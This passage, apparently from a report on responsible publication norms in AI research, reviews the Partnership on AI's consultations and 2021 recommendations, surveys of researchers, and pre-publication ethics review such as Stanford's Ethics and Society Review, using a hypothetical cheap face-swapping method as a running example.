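The workshop also took written submissions of up to four pages, which reviewers read without knowing who had written them. In the call for papers, NeurIPS (2020) invited case studies of research that had caused harm, assessments of pre-publication review and staged release, and proposals for giving affected populations a say in publication norms. The organisers accepted 15 papers. Two dealt with places that the panels hardly represented: Chinasa Okolo wrote about deploying AI in low-resource settings, and Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues wrote about why methods for algorithmic fairness do not transfer easily to India. Anonymous submission gives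 unknown people a chance, and four pages leave room for evidence. But a call like this only attracts people who write academic papers in English and have time to do so unpaid.

### The questionnaire

Partnership on AI's online form, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, was open to anyone, took ten minutes, and could be answered anonymously. It listed 13 possible activities on publication norms, including a tool to help researchers assess risks, guidance on setting up an internal review, a steering committee of experts, and lobbying for regulation of AI publications. Respondents rated each activity as actively harmful, wasteful, a good idea in general, important, or something they would use themselves.

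The "actively harmful" option is good, because many questionnaires give respondents no way to say that an idea would do harm. Otherwise the scale is poor. Three of the five answers are favourable and none is neutral. The top answer also measures something different from the one below it, since a professor may think guidance on internal review is important without needing it personally. Because each activity is rated separately, a respondent can approve of all 13, which does not help an organisation that has the staff for only two or three. Asking respondents to divide ten points among the activities would have forced them to choose.

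The open questions were better. The Partnership asked whether respondents' organisations had a review process, how well it worked, and which publication practices had succeeded or fallen short. Insiders can answer these questions from what they know, but most people can only guess whether a steering committee would help. It is unclear what became of the answers. In the white paper's note on its convenings and research, the Partnership mentions the NeurIPS and Montreal workshops, small consultations, and studies of biosecurity and cybersecurity, but not the questionnaire.

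A coalition with little money could use these formats in a different order. It could begin with the open questions to collect real cases, then build a simulation around the hardest ones. Written submissions could then fill the gaps the simulation exposed. A rating exercise makes most sense at the end, when there are definite proposals to rate.

### Who was heard

The Partnership on AI learned that researchers disagreed more widely than the dinner poll had suggested. Some thought downstream consequences were not their responsibility. Others felt responsible for them but did not know what to do. Many more agreed that the outcome mattered but disagreed about methods, or about how to weigh uncertain benefits against uncertain harms. Guidance would most help the people who felt responsible but ill-equipped, and a poll about whether review is desirable can easily miss them.

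The white paper's acknowledgments are the best public evidence of who shaped the result. They are an imperfect measure, since they leave out people who attended an event and said something useful there. They name 29 people from outside the Partnership's staff: nine who made significant contributions and 20 who gave feedback. Sorted by the affiliations printed beside their names, they look like this:

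| Affiliation | Significant contributors | Gave feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 | 6 |
| Company and university | 0 | 2 |
| University | 2 | 9 |
| Non-profit or advocacy group | 3 | 2 |
| Government body | 1 | 0 |
| Scientific journal | 1 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 |

Civil society supplied a third of the significant contributors, more than a simple total would suggest. Ten of the 29 had a company affiliation, and seven of those ten worked for Microsoft, Google or Google's DeepMind. This gave two corporate groups a lot of influence, though some of the seven were critics of their own industry's habits.

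Of the 29, 18 had also organised the NeurIPS workshop, spoken at it, reviewed its papers or written one. This overlap is natural, because people who care about a subject turn up more than once, but it means that the workshop and the written feedback were not independent checks on each other. Agreement between them may only show that the same people had not changed their minds. Grace Abuhamad is the only listed workshop-paper author among the 29, so the papers on India and on low-resource settings brought new perspectives to the workshop, but their authors did not take part in the drafting.

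Almost all the organisations in the acknowledgments are American or British, and none has its headquarters in Asia, Africa or Latin America. The Partnership argued that North America and Europe had an obligation to lead by example because so many researchers and conferences are there, which is a fair reason to start with them. But it also warned that cultures differ in what they consider harmful, that some ethical concepts translate badly, and that non-native English speakers may struggle to express their views. A few translated consultations would have tested how much these problems matter.

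People affected by AI were nearly absent. The NeurIPS panel about harms included Sherry Stanley, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks such as labelling training data. The acknowledgments list nobody representing data workers or the minorities whom face recognition might be used to watch. Such people may have little to say about the release of a model's code, but they often know how a system works in practice. One of the Partnership's own hypothetical cases involved a researcher who overlooked an obvious harm to a vulnerable community.

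The list also included nobody from a security company, a bank's fraud department or a newsroom, an absence that has received less attention. If a delay is meant to let defenders prepare, conveners should ask them how long they need and what they would do with the time.

Attendance also affected the recommendations. The Partnership addressed the white paper to researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, partly because these groups were well represented among its members and had been most active in its consultations. It addressed no recommendations to funders, although it had identified a case in which the only problem was a funder's insistence on publishing everything. An official from one funder, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, had even spoken at the NeurIPS workshop.

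The Partnership narrowed its invitations in February 2022, when it and two research organisations, Canada's CIFAR and Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, convened conference organisers and ethics specialists. A short invitation list suits a question that only a few people have the power to settle. In the three organisations' *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), the participants urged conferences to invite people affected by AI as speakers, budget for their travel and ask them what payment they would find helpful. The same advice applies to coalitions, because a data worker loses a day's pay to attend a consultation that company employees attend on salary.

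### What larger surveys found

The results of these small gatherings can be compared with a survey, published in 2021, of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research before publication to assess potential harms. This doesn't conflict with the dinner poll, where review was only one of three positions with significant support, because the dinner guests had to choose between review and openness while the survey respondents could endorse both. Neither result shows how many researchers would let a reviewer block their own paper.

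The options a survey offers can greatly change its result, as happened in surveys on whether conferences should make their peer reviews public. In 2013 Soergel and colleagues offered a choice between fully open and closed reviewing, and 80 per cent of respondents recommended fully open reviewing. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) describes a newer survey that also offered partly open policies. Only 25 to 40 per cent supported fully open policies, depending on the policy, while 85 to 90 per cent wanted policies that were at least partly open. Opinion may have changed in twelve years, but the middle option probably explains much of the difference. A coalition should therefore ask separately whether anyone should review a risky paper, and whether the reviewer may only comment or may also delay or block it.

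Recent surveys have mostly asked about related subjects, so it is hard to say whether support for pre-publication review has risen or fallen. The largest, from University College London, is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024 by researchers with recent AI preprints. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 10.6 per cent named malicious use, the most common answer. Another 9.9 per cent named incorrect or inappropriate use, and 8.8 per cent misinformation. Only 3 per cent chose existential risk. This suggests that a coalition will get a better hearing if it talks about fraud and forgery than about human extinction, although researchers who worry about misuse may not want to restrict papers.

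The sample was much broader than the Partnership's circle. About 17 per cent of respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and 8 per cent worked in China. But O'Donovan and colleagues offered the questionnaire only in English, and about 4 per cent of the nearly 100,000 people they invited gave usable responses. Researchers who were too busy or indifferent to reply may well think differently from those who did.

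The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier summary of the same survey, reports that researchers want the public involved once the technology exists, not while they are deciding what to build. If a coalition lets researchers choose whom to invite, they will probably invite the public late, if at all. This is awkward because the guests at the 2019 dinner thought the design stage was the best time to prevent misuse.

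Interviews give a more detailed picture of opinion inside the leading companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former employees of those companies. They found some participants by asking earlier ones to recommend people who might disagree with them. Any coalition could easily do the same to reduce the risk of hearing only one view.

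Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer about what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. The most common explanation for secrecy was competitive advantage, mentioned in 12 interviews, followed by limited computing power, mentioned in ten. Only six interviews raised security or fear that the capability would spread. Participants were divided over regulatory "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

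In 2019 the Partnership and OpenAI asked whether a company should publish a dangerous advance. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed worried more about progress that outsiders would never see. A convener writing a questionnaire now would need to ask what a company should disclose about a model it does not release. None of the Partnership's 13 activities covered that question.

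## Turning a consultation into recommendations: the six of 2021

The consultations had shown that researchers wanted any restrictions to follow a common standard, but disagreed about when to restrict and even about whether harm was their concern. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI responded with six recommendations that ask many people to do a little more work. It addressed two to each of three audiences:

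- Individual researchers should report more about their work in their papers, and make it normal to discuss its downstream consequences.
- Research leaders, such as professors and managers, should review those consequences earlier in a project, and commend people who point out harms.
- Conferences and journals should assess how well authors discuss consequences, and set up a separate review to decide what to do about dangerous papers.

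The Partnership called the recommendations a first step when it announced them, and it asked for comments. *Should all AI research be published?* (Harris, 2021) summarises an interview with Rosie Campbell, who led the writing. She wanted norms that would intrude on research as little as possible, because a single team that rejects a norm can undermine everyone else's efforts. Light norms are a sensible way to get agreement on everyday habits, but they are less suited to the rare result that would be dangerous if even one team published it, because they cannot stop that team.

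A hypothetical paper shows what the six recommendations would involve. Suppose a doctoral student finds a cheaper way to replace one person's face with another's in a video. Existing methods of the same quality need eight graphics processors for a week to learn a new face, while hers needs one processor for six hours. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, the cost of a convincing fake falls from about $2,700 to $12.

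### What researchers should report and discuss

The first recommendation is that authors report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. This applies even to preprints and blog posts, and even when nobody requires it.

The Partnership complained that machine-learning papers often present a better score or a new technique without making clear how large an advance it is or what it is for. This makes it hard to weigh benefits against risks. It thought researchers doing clearly risky work should name a legitimate use and point to remedies, though it did not want every paper to have a socially useful purpose. Its example was video manipulation, with film effects as the use and software that detects altered images as the remedy. The student would write that her method matches existing quality with less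 than 1 per cent of the computation and that she intends it for film studios. She would name the detectors that still catch its output, and she would also have to discuss fraud and forged pornography. The current NeurIPS checklist, which *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reproduces, contains similar advice on remedies, such as restricting access to a model or publishing a defence alongside an attack.

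There were three reasons for reporting computing power. Other researchers need the figure to repeat the experiment, training large models affects the environment, and the figure indicates what a malicious actor would need to build something similar. For the third purpose, it matters which figure authors report. Suppose the student used 4,000 processor-hours, mostly on experiments that failed. Somebody who has read her paper can use the method for $12, while somebody who hasn't would need her skill and about $8,000 of computing to discover it. The gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of what publication saves an attacker, so authors should report both. The NeurIPS checklist, reproduced in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), asks for the computing power of each run and an estimate of the total. But authors need only disclose whether the whole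 project, including failed experiments left out of the paper, required more, so the student could comply without reporting the 4,000 hours.

Many authors still report too little about the computing they used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) notes that several major conferences require authors to describe their computing resources. But *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) checked 240 papers on language processing that named their processors, and only 92 gave any indication of how much the processors had been used. A bank's fraud department that knows a team had eight processors still can't tell whether a forger would need them for an hour or a month.

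The second recommendation is to talk about consequences throughout a project, because this was not a standard part of research culture at most institutions. The Partnership suggested holding a seminar on one's own work, asking a supervisor what could go wrong, collaborating with people in other disciplines, and writing fiction about how others might use the technology. It hoped such conversations would reveal less risky ways to do the work, and perhaps new research questions.

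The Partnership's project page suggests that researchers imagine an assistant approaching their desk two weeks after publication, looking full of dread, and work out what has happened. They might also ask why, in a year's time, they could regret having published, and why they could regret not having published. Asking both questions is useful because people who worry about misuse easily forget that not publishing can also be a mistake. For the student, a seminar would take an afternoon. It would be most valuable if someone in the room knew that some banks identify customers by video call, which a computer vision specialist might never have considered.

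### Effort in proportion to the contribution

To limit the burden, the Partnership proposed a rule of thumb that the more a paper contributes, the more original thought its authors should give to the consequences. An incremental advance may need only a short statement citing a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a breakthrough or a novel application calls for a proper analysis. Authors should concentrate on the marginal capability their paper adds, meaning what it lets people do that they could not do before. Without this focus, papers on face recognition, for example, would all repeat the same points about surveillance.

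The rule could save a lot of time. NeurIPS received over 11,000 submissions in 2020 (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*), and spending two hours on each would take more than 22,000 hours. If the important papers, say one in 20, got ten hours each and the rest got 15 minutes, the total would be about 8,100 hours, and the important papers would still get five times as much time as under the two-hour approach.

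But a paper's technical contribution is only a rough guide to its danger. The student's videos look no better than existing fakes, and a reviewer might call her method just an engineering improvement. Yet it cuts the cost of forging video from $2,700 to $12, so people who could never have paid the higher price can now do it. The Partnership acknowledged in a footnote that a small improvement could push a harmful technology past a tipping point into widespread use. It wanted authors to consider this effect specifically if their paper made something vastly easier to do on a large scale. Otherwise it preferred to leave tipping points to the separate review, because authors would gain little by listing well-known harms again. This depends on somebody noticing the paper and referring it to the review, which is less likely if the authors have written only one line about harm.

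Small advances also add up. If ten successive papers each halve the cost of making a fake, the cost falls about a thousandfold, yet every author can truthfully call the contribution incremental. All ten papers may cite the same discussion of harms, written when fakes were expensive. For the rule to work, someone has to keep those discussions up to date, and the Partnership gave nobody that job. A coalition could do it for a few areas, such as face-swapping and voice imitation, which might help authors more than another general guide.

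### Earlier review and credit for honesty

The third recommendation is that research leaders discuss possible consequences when a team first explores an idea, and again as the work develops. This could mean regular conversations or a formal approval process, with a more thorough review for high-stakes work. The Partnership suggested asking some participants to imagine every way a project could affect the world and others to devise remedies. Leaders could also add a social scientist to the team, seek the views of vulnerable communities, and publish their review process. If laboratories deal with risks early, conferences and journals should rarely need to withhold a paper.

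A supervisor might ask the student in the first month whether the method has to work from photographs of a stranger. The student could instead design it around a short recording session in which an actor makes a set series of expressions. A film studio could easily arrange such a session, but a blackmailer usually could not. Somebody might later adapt the method to ordinary photographs, but that would take skill and time. If the supervisor asked only after six months of experiments on photographs, the student would have to start again.

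The Partnership considered the committees that review research on human subjects as a model, but saw several obstacles. These committees focus on participants, work differently in each country and need a lot of resources. American rules also do not require their approval for privately funded research, and exempt some uses of second-hand data, which much of machine learning relies on. An informal review is more flexible and needs fewer resources, but it is less rigorous, and the Partnership accepted that it might not catch every risk at first.

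There is now some evidence that early review changes research. Stanford University required researchers to complete an ethics and society review before they received a grant from one of its AI programmes. *ESR* (2021) reports that 58 per cent of the researchers surveyed felt the process had influenced the design of their project.

Reviewing finished papers seems to change less. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 papers that reviewers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, had flagged for ethical concerns and that appeared elsewhere after being withdrawn or rejected. Of these, 217 showed no visible change relating to the concern, 153 showed mainly changes in wording, and only 76, or 17 per cent, showed changes in methods or procedures. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Stanford's figure rests on researchers'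 own impressions, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents and would have missed any project that researchers abandoned because of a flag. But both results fit the Partnership's view that the best time to intervene is before the work is done.

The fourth recommendation is to commend people who identify harms. The Partnership recognised that researchers may fear that they will lose a grant, a publication or a client, or that a slow review will let a rival publish first. It argued that institutions also benefit from finding a problem early, since they might otherwise have to withdraw the work after a public scandal.

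This recommendation is the least developed of the six, and unlike the one on early review, it has no list of steps. Praise from a supervisor will not make up for losing a discovery to a rival. Prunkl and colleagues had proposed more tangible rewards, including prizes for good impact statements and encouragement for other authors to cite them. The project page had also described a way to protect credit for delayed work. The author publishes a hash, a short code computed from the paper's text. When the paper appears, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the author had written the paper by the date of the hash. The student's department could nominate her for a prize for her account of bank fraud, and a hash would let her delay publication until a detector exists without losing her claim to the method.

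### Two separate judgements about a paper

The fifth recommendation, for conferences and journals, builds on *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a proposal first posted in 2018. It called for reviewers to insist that papers rigorously consider all reasonable effects on society, good and bad. As a starting point, it suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. The Partnership wanted reviewers to judge the breadth and depth of this discussion, much as they judge whether authors know the earlier literature. A poor discussion would count against the paper, but reviewers would not decide whether its harms should prevent publication. For example, they could mark down the face-swapping paper for failing to discuss bank fraud, but not for making such fraud easier.

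That decision belongs to the separate review in the sixth recommendation. Hecht and colleagues would publish even a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good, but would count a record of harmful projects against researchers who sought jobs or promotion. The Partnership went further. It wanted a panel from several disciplines to examine papers that met the usual standard but posed a significant risk. The panel would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by removing details, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It might publish the student's explanation and results but have her share the code only with film studios and researchers who build detectors. A skilled programmer could still rebuild the method from the paper, but most petty fraudsters could not.

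The Partnership separated the two judgements partly because they require different expertise. Someone who can tell whether a face-swapping method works may know little about blackmail. The Partnership also wanted authors to be able to discuss harms frankly without giving reviewers a reason to reject their papers. This requires a second group of reviewers, in a field that already struggles to find enough for the first. ICML, another large conference, now has part of such a system. Its 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), lets a reviewer flag a paper for ethics review and choose the expertise needed.

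### What the Partnership took from Montreal

Several of these ideas had appeared in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's submission after the workshops of May 2020. Both organisations wanted authors to write about broader impacts, reviewers to consider risk, teams to consider consequences before starting work, and outside experts to help. The Partnership may have taken these ideas from the institute, but it also drew on Hecht, Prunkl and their colleagues, who had made similar suggestions. The Partnership was more flexible than the institute, which wanted every conference to require an impact statement. Under the Partnership's version, authors could put the discussion in supplementary material or spread it through the paper.

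The institute wanted requirements for authors to increase with a paper's risk, while the Partnership wanted them to increase with the paper's contribution. The Partnership's rule is easier to apply because reviewers already assess contribution. The institute's rule fits the purpose of the requirements better, and it works better for the cheap face-swapping method.

The Partnership left out the institute's numerical risk score, public list of rejected papers and appeals committee. It also dropped the proposals to allow extra pages for failed experiments and to make researchers publish expected results in advance. The score would have required some agreement on which research is risky, and the Partnership said the field had none. Leaving out the appeals committee is harder to defend, since the Partnership itself warned that authors would resent decisions that seemed arbitrary.

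The institute had suggested, almost in passing, that authors say where they had submitted a paper before, why reviewers had rejected it, and how they had dealt with the objections. With hindsight, this was the most regrettable omission from the six recommendations. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. They now recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. Under the 2021 recommendations, the student could promise to restrict her code, have the paper rejected anyway, and submit it elsewhere to reviewers who knew nothing of the promise.

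### Proposals the Partnership left for later

The Partnership proposed a database of AI researchers, ethicists and other specialists to carry out its separate reviews. The project page describes a pool of advisers bound by non-disclosure agreements, so that companies could consult them without fear of leaks. The pool might include science-fiction writers, because they are practised at imagining how technology could go wrong. Organisations that took the advice might earn a stamp of approval. Payment remained a problem because, although reviewing is often part of an academic's job, community representatives may have no employer to pay for their time.

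Another idea was a body like the United States' National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on dual-use research in biology. The government created it after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and the Partnership hoped that AI would not need a similar shock. But the board serves only one country, and its power is uncertain. It once recommended removing details from a study of bird flu, then changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists and journals would have followed the recommendation.

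The Partnership also considered sorting research into risk levels, like the biosafety levels that tell laboratories what precautions a microbe requires. It listed factors that might put work in a higher level:

- making some activity vastly easier to carry out on a large scale
- affecting vulnerable communities or using protected characteristics, such as race
- advancing a contentious field significantly
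- departing radically from the usual designs of machine-learning systems
- imitating people or human abilities
- having applications that could infringe civil liberties or weaken institutions

The face-swapping paper clearly meets the first and fifth conditions, however small its technical contribution. Risk levels would therefore have corrected the main weakness of the proportionality rule and set a threshold for when a paper gets separate review. This makes them the most important of the unfinished proposals. But the list leaves open how many conditions a paper must meet to be high-risk, and whether some matter more than others. Journals in stem-cell research had based their ethical guidelines on the views of an international scientific society, but AI researchers had reached no such consensus for journals to follow.

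Two further problems concerned companies. The Partnership suggested that authors disclose any changes their employers had made to a paper, though it did not know how anyone would enforce this. It also wanted companies to develop common rules for deployment, because in AI there is often no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. AI companies had nothing like aviation's established safety standards and ways of holding people to account. None of the six recommendations would apply if a start-up launched a phone app that used the student's method.

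### Testing the recommendations against their own dangers

The Partnership ended its main text with a frank list of ways the recommendations could go wrong. Most have at least a partial safeguard.

| Danger | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| The work takes more time than it is worth | Short statements for small advances; a database of reviewers |
| Authors treat the task as box-ticking and come to resent it | Example statements; discussion during the project |
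| A review creates a false sense of security | Review at several stages; a panel from several disciplines |
| Authors hide serious risks | Separate judgements of discussion and danger; praise for people who identify harms |
| Impact statements guide attackers | Reviewers see the full discussion, readers a redacted one |
| Harmless or useful research goes unpublished | Restrictions only in rare cases; partial publication where possible |
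| Cultures disagree about harm | Workshops on the differences; human-rights law as a common reference |

Box-ticking was already a problem with the NeurIPS statements of 2020. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which most researchers had spent less than two hours on their statements. That alone proves little, since two hours would be generous for a minor paper under the proportionality rule. Stronger evidence comes from *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), which found that only 24 per cent of a sample of about 300 statements indicated who might be responsible for dealing with a harm.

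The proportionality rule makes box-ticking less tedious but also easier, because authors can copy one citation from paper to paper. Hecht and colleagues expected some boilerplate and thought it better than silence. It is probably not better if writing it convinces researchers that the exercise is pointless, an attitude that Prunkl and colleagues feared could spread to responsible research in general. Discussion during a project is a better safeguard, since a colleague can ask a follow-up question. Srikumar and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the white paper, later suggested that conferences might start with voluntary reviews, which give authors less reason to game the process.

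Repeated review offers some protection against false security, because a team may notice later what it missed at first. But every review in the six recommendations takes place before publication. In the student's case, the most useful evidence would come afterwards, when it became clear whether anyone had built an app and whether detectors still worked. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had mentioned ML Retrospectives, a project in which researchers wrote about the shortcomings of their earlier papers. Asking researchers to do this a year after publishing a high-risk paper would have filled the gap with little extra work.

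Separating the two judgements only partly protects authors who are honest about serious risks. The Partnership warned against basing a decision *solely* on the risks that authors list, so the list can still count against them. Whoever refers papers to the panel will probably have read it too. If describing the risk of bank fraud in full makes a referral more likely, the student has a reason to be vague. A conference could remove much of this temptation by referring papers according to their subject, for example every paper on impersonating real people, whatever the authors had written. But it would first have to decide which subjects were risky, which the Partnership left for later.

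Companies have further reasons to play down risks, such as legal liability. The Partnership feared they might discuss minor problems to distract from those in their main business. An independent panel could help if it had enough information. The Partnership also worried that authors would understate their contribution to avoid the extra work. This seems unlikely at conferences, where authors have to persuade reviewers that their contribution is large.

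How much to redact from an impact statement depends on whether attackers lack ideas or means. Blackmailers already know what they could do with fake video, so the student gives nothing away by mentioning it. They may not know that her method can fool a particular bank's identity check, so she should leave that out and tell the bank. The computing cost is a harder case, because a fraudster would find it useful to know that a fake costs $12. But anyone who got the method working would soon find that out, while defenders who didn't know might keep preparing for criminals with $2,700 to spend.

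## Setting up review before publication inside a research organisation

The Partnership on AI wanted research leaders to review possible harms early but left them to work out the procedure. Many researchers have little practice or institutional support to build on. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed 48 people who work on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Although 77 per cent considered misuse at least somewhat important to their research, only 46 per cent thought about it often or always, and almost a third did nothing to prevent it. Only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institutions' support. Another 208 people began the questionnaire but didn't finish it, so the 48 who did probably care more about misuse than most of their colleagues do.

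### The steps of a review

A laboratory that publishes 200 papers a year can't examine each one closely, so review begins with quick sorting. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed that members of a review board read the abstract, skim the relevant parts of the paper and exempt it if it is clearly harmless. At the publication rates of the time, they expected boards to fully review only three to ten decisions. OpenAI, for instance, listed 18 publications for 2022.

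An abstract can be a poor guide to danger because it describes the idea, while the harm may come from code or a trained model released with the paper. The student with the cheap face-swapping method would probably describe it as a gain in efficiency. Sorting would work better if authors also listed everything they planned to release and said what each item would make cheaper or easier to do.

Having two people sort the papers also helps. Suppose four of the 200 papers are dangerous, and each reader misses one in four dangerous papers and needlessly refers one in 20 harmless ones. A single reader would refer about 13 papers a year to the panel and miss one dangerous paper. If two people read separately and either can refer a paper, referrals rise to about 23 a year, but both readers miss the same dangerous paper only once every four years. A needless referral takes only a few hours, so it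 is sensible to let either reader refer a paper, even though it is not sensible to let any laboratory veto publication.

When a paper is referred, its authors then answer written questions, and a panel that includes someone from outside their field reads the answers with the paper. Wasil and colleagues suggest a deadline of about two weeks. Their board could recommend publishing the paper, publishing it with some details removed, or not publishing it. The panel should give the authors its reasons in writing, so that they can fix the problem or contest the decision and later panels can treat similar papers alike. Appeals should go to people who did not sit on the panel. Wasil and colleagues would let a team appeal against a delay by arguing that publication would help safety research more than it would help rivals or criminals.

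A decision to withhold work also needs a date for reconsidering it. Crootof notes that researchers can publish withheld work later but cannot take back what they have published. This favours caution, but taken too far the argument would justify withholding almost everything, and she warns that it could paralyse useful research.

Wasil and colleagues propose a compromise called "responsive release", in which a team puts a time-stamped paper in an encrypted private archive, with a note explaining why it has not published. The team publishes once another team announces much the same finding, and may also publish after a set period if nobody has. The set period is the more important condition, because criminals don't publish what they find and a rival company may use the same method in secret. A team that waits for somebody else to publish could leave defenders uninformed long after attackers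 have caught up.

### Questions for the authors

Three published lists are good sources of review questions. Crootof's has ten factors, from the source of a harm to the benefits lost by not publishing. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, rates a result on five scales: how much harm it could do, how soon, how hard it is to obtain, how much skill it takes, and how easily anyone could foresee or notice its misuse. Kaffee and colleagues wrote a checklist of eight yes-or-no questions for language research, based on the harms their survey respondents described. A laboratory could combine the three lists as follows.

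| Question | Source |
|---|---|
| What is the work for, and what will you release? | Kaffee and colleagues (intended use) |
| Could harm come from an accident, deliberate misuse or a gradual change in society? | Crootof |
| Could anyone use the work for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation? | Kaffee and colleagues |
| Who would suffer, and would they find out and have any redress? | Crootof |
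| How severe, likely, imminent and lasting is the harm? | Crootof; Hagendorff |
| What skills, data and equipment would a wrongdoer need? | Hagendorff |
| Could anyone prevent, detect or reverse the harm? | Crootof; Hagendorff |
| What have you done to limit misuse? | Kaffee and colleagues |
| What would the world lose if you did not publish? | Crootof |

The checklist's yes-or-no questions are quick to answer but not very useful for sorting papers. Almost any capable language model could help with surveillance, military work, oppression and propaganda, so its authors would have to answer yes to all four. The checklist also asks whether the authors' institution has trained them to think about misuse and whether its ethics board has approved the work. These answers are more informative about the employer than about the paper, and a coalition could collect them to find out which of its members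 have no review.

Hagendorff's scales allow for degrees of danger, but a panel shouldn't add up the ratings, because a high rating doesn't always mean more danger. It does on the harm scale, but on the skill scale it means that few people could cause the harm. Crootof's list is the fullest, and the only one of the three that includes a question about the downsides of not publishing. Without that question, a panel hears mainly reasons to refuse publication.

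### Starting at design or at submission

Kaffee and colleagues found that researchers mostly think about misuse when choosing an idea and when writing it up. *ESR*, the evaluation of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, argues for starting review at the design stage, before researchers have settled on their data, models and methods of evaluation. One researcher told the evaluators that the panel had raised problems with data collection after the data had been collected. Wasil and colleagues also want researchers to contact the board early, particularly before a large training run.

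Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often clearer once the code or model exists. At the design stage, nobody knows how well a face-swapping method will work or how much it will cost, and many projects fail. A laboratory therefore needs a short review at the start and another before release, and the team should return to the review panel in between if a result is unexpected.

Early review is also easier to enforce, because it can come when researchers need something from the organisation, such as grant money at Stanford. *ESR* suggests that companies could similarly tie review to decisions about hiring staff or interns. Computing time might work even better, since a large training run needs approval anyway.

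Once a paper is finished, its authors can put it on a preprint server, which publishes papers without full peer review. Hagendorff cites an article on ethics in mathematics that says mathematicians who are asked what they would do with an algorithm that broke common encryption typically answer that they would post it online at once, because they have a right to publish their work. A review that starts at submission depends heavily on the goodwill of researchers who think this way.

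### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford set up its review in 2020. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) must submit about a page describing the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and how they will reduce those risks. HAI judges proposals on merit first, so the review panel only has to consider those HAI would like to fund.

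At least two professors read each proposal, including one who knows the field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and may ask the researchers to respond. To avoid conflict between colleagues, the professors' first comments are anonymous and the panel's chairs handle any further discussion. HAI keeps the final decision but releases the money only after the process is complete.

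In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked for a response on 16, including all six large ones, and eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned, which is good evidence that outsiders notice things a team misses.

There is less evidence that the projects changed. In a survey, 58 per cent of researchers said the review had influenced their design, but 12 of the 35 smaller projects did not answer. If the review influenced none of those 12, the share falls to about 38 per cent. In interviews covering 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change, and two of these changes were significant. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. All survey respondents were willing to go through the review again, although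 37 per cent of those whose proposals had passed without further discussion would do so only if required.

Some of the panel's decisions on misuse look lenient. One team was developing models to analyse satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian states might use them for mass surveillance. It argued that such states already had the resources to collect their own data, and promised to concentrate on sustainability. The panel objected that naming a risk does nothing to prevent it, but let the proposal through without asking for a reply. Another team, building a sensor to detect stress at work, agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That might influence other researchers but would not stop an oppressive employer from misusing the sensor. One year's results are not enough to tell whether a panel that supports every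 proposal is good at improving them or reluctant to refuse any.

Early applicants often named a risk in their statements and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to say what they would do about it. Fourteen of the 35 smaller proposals discussed matters such as participants' consent, which belong to the committee on human subjects. NeurIPS authors had likewise confused research ethics with downstream consequences in 2020. Researchers also asked for more examples and more specific questions, which suggests that asking them to write about risks without guidance is a poor way to begin.

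The scheme has lasted, and Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that it had covered more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. Deliberate misuse was a risk in 61 per cent of HAI's projects, second only to bias. In one case, the review clearly affected a dangerous project. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and an example in the instructions led them to realise that somebody could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel, which had no ready answer and began to develop its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

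Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, still requires the one-page statement for grants of up to $75,000. It lists the panel's recommendation among the criteria for choosing winners. The scheme reviews plans and does not decide what researchers may publish. Its design included a yearly check through the grant report, but a laboratory copying it would need to add a second review before release.

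### Who should decide

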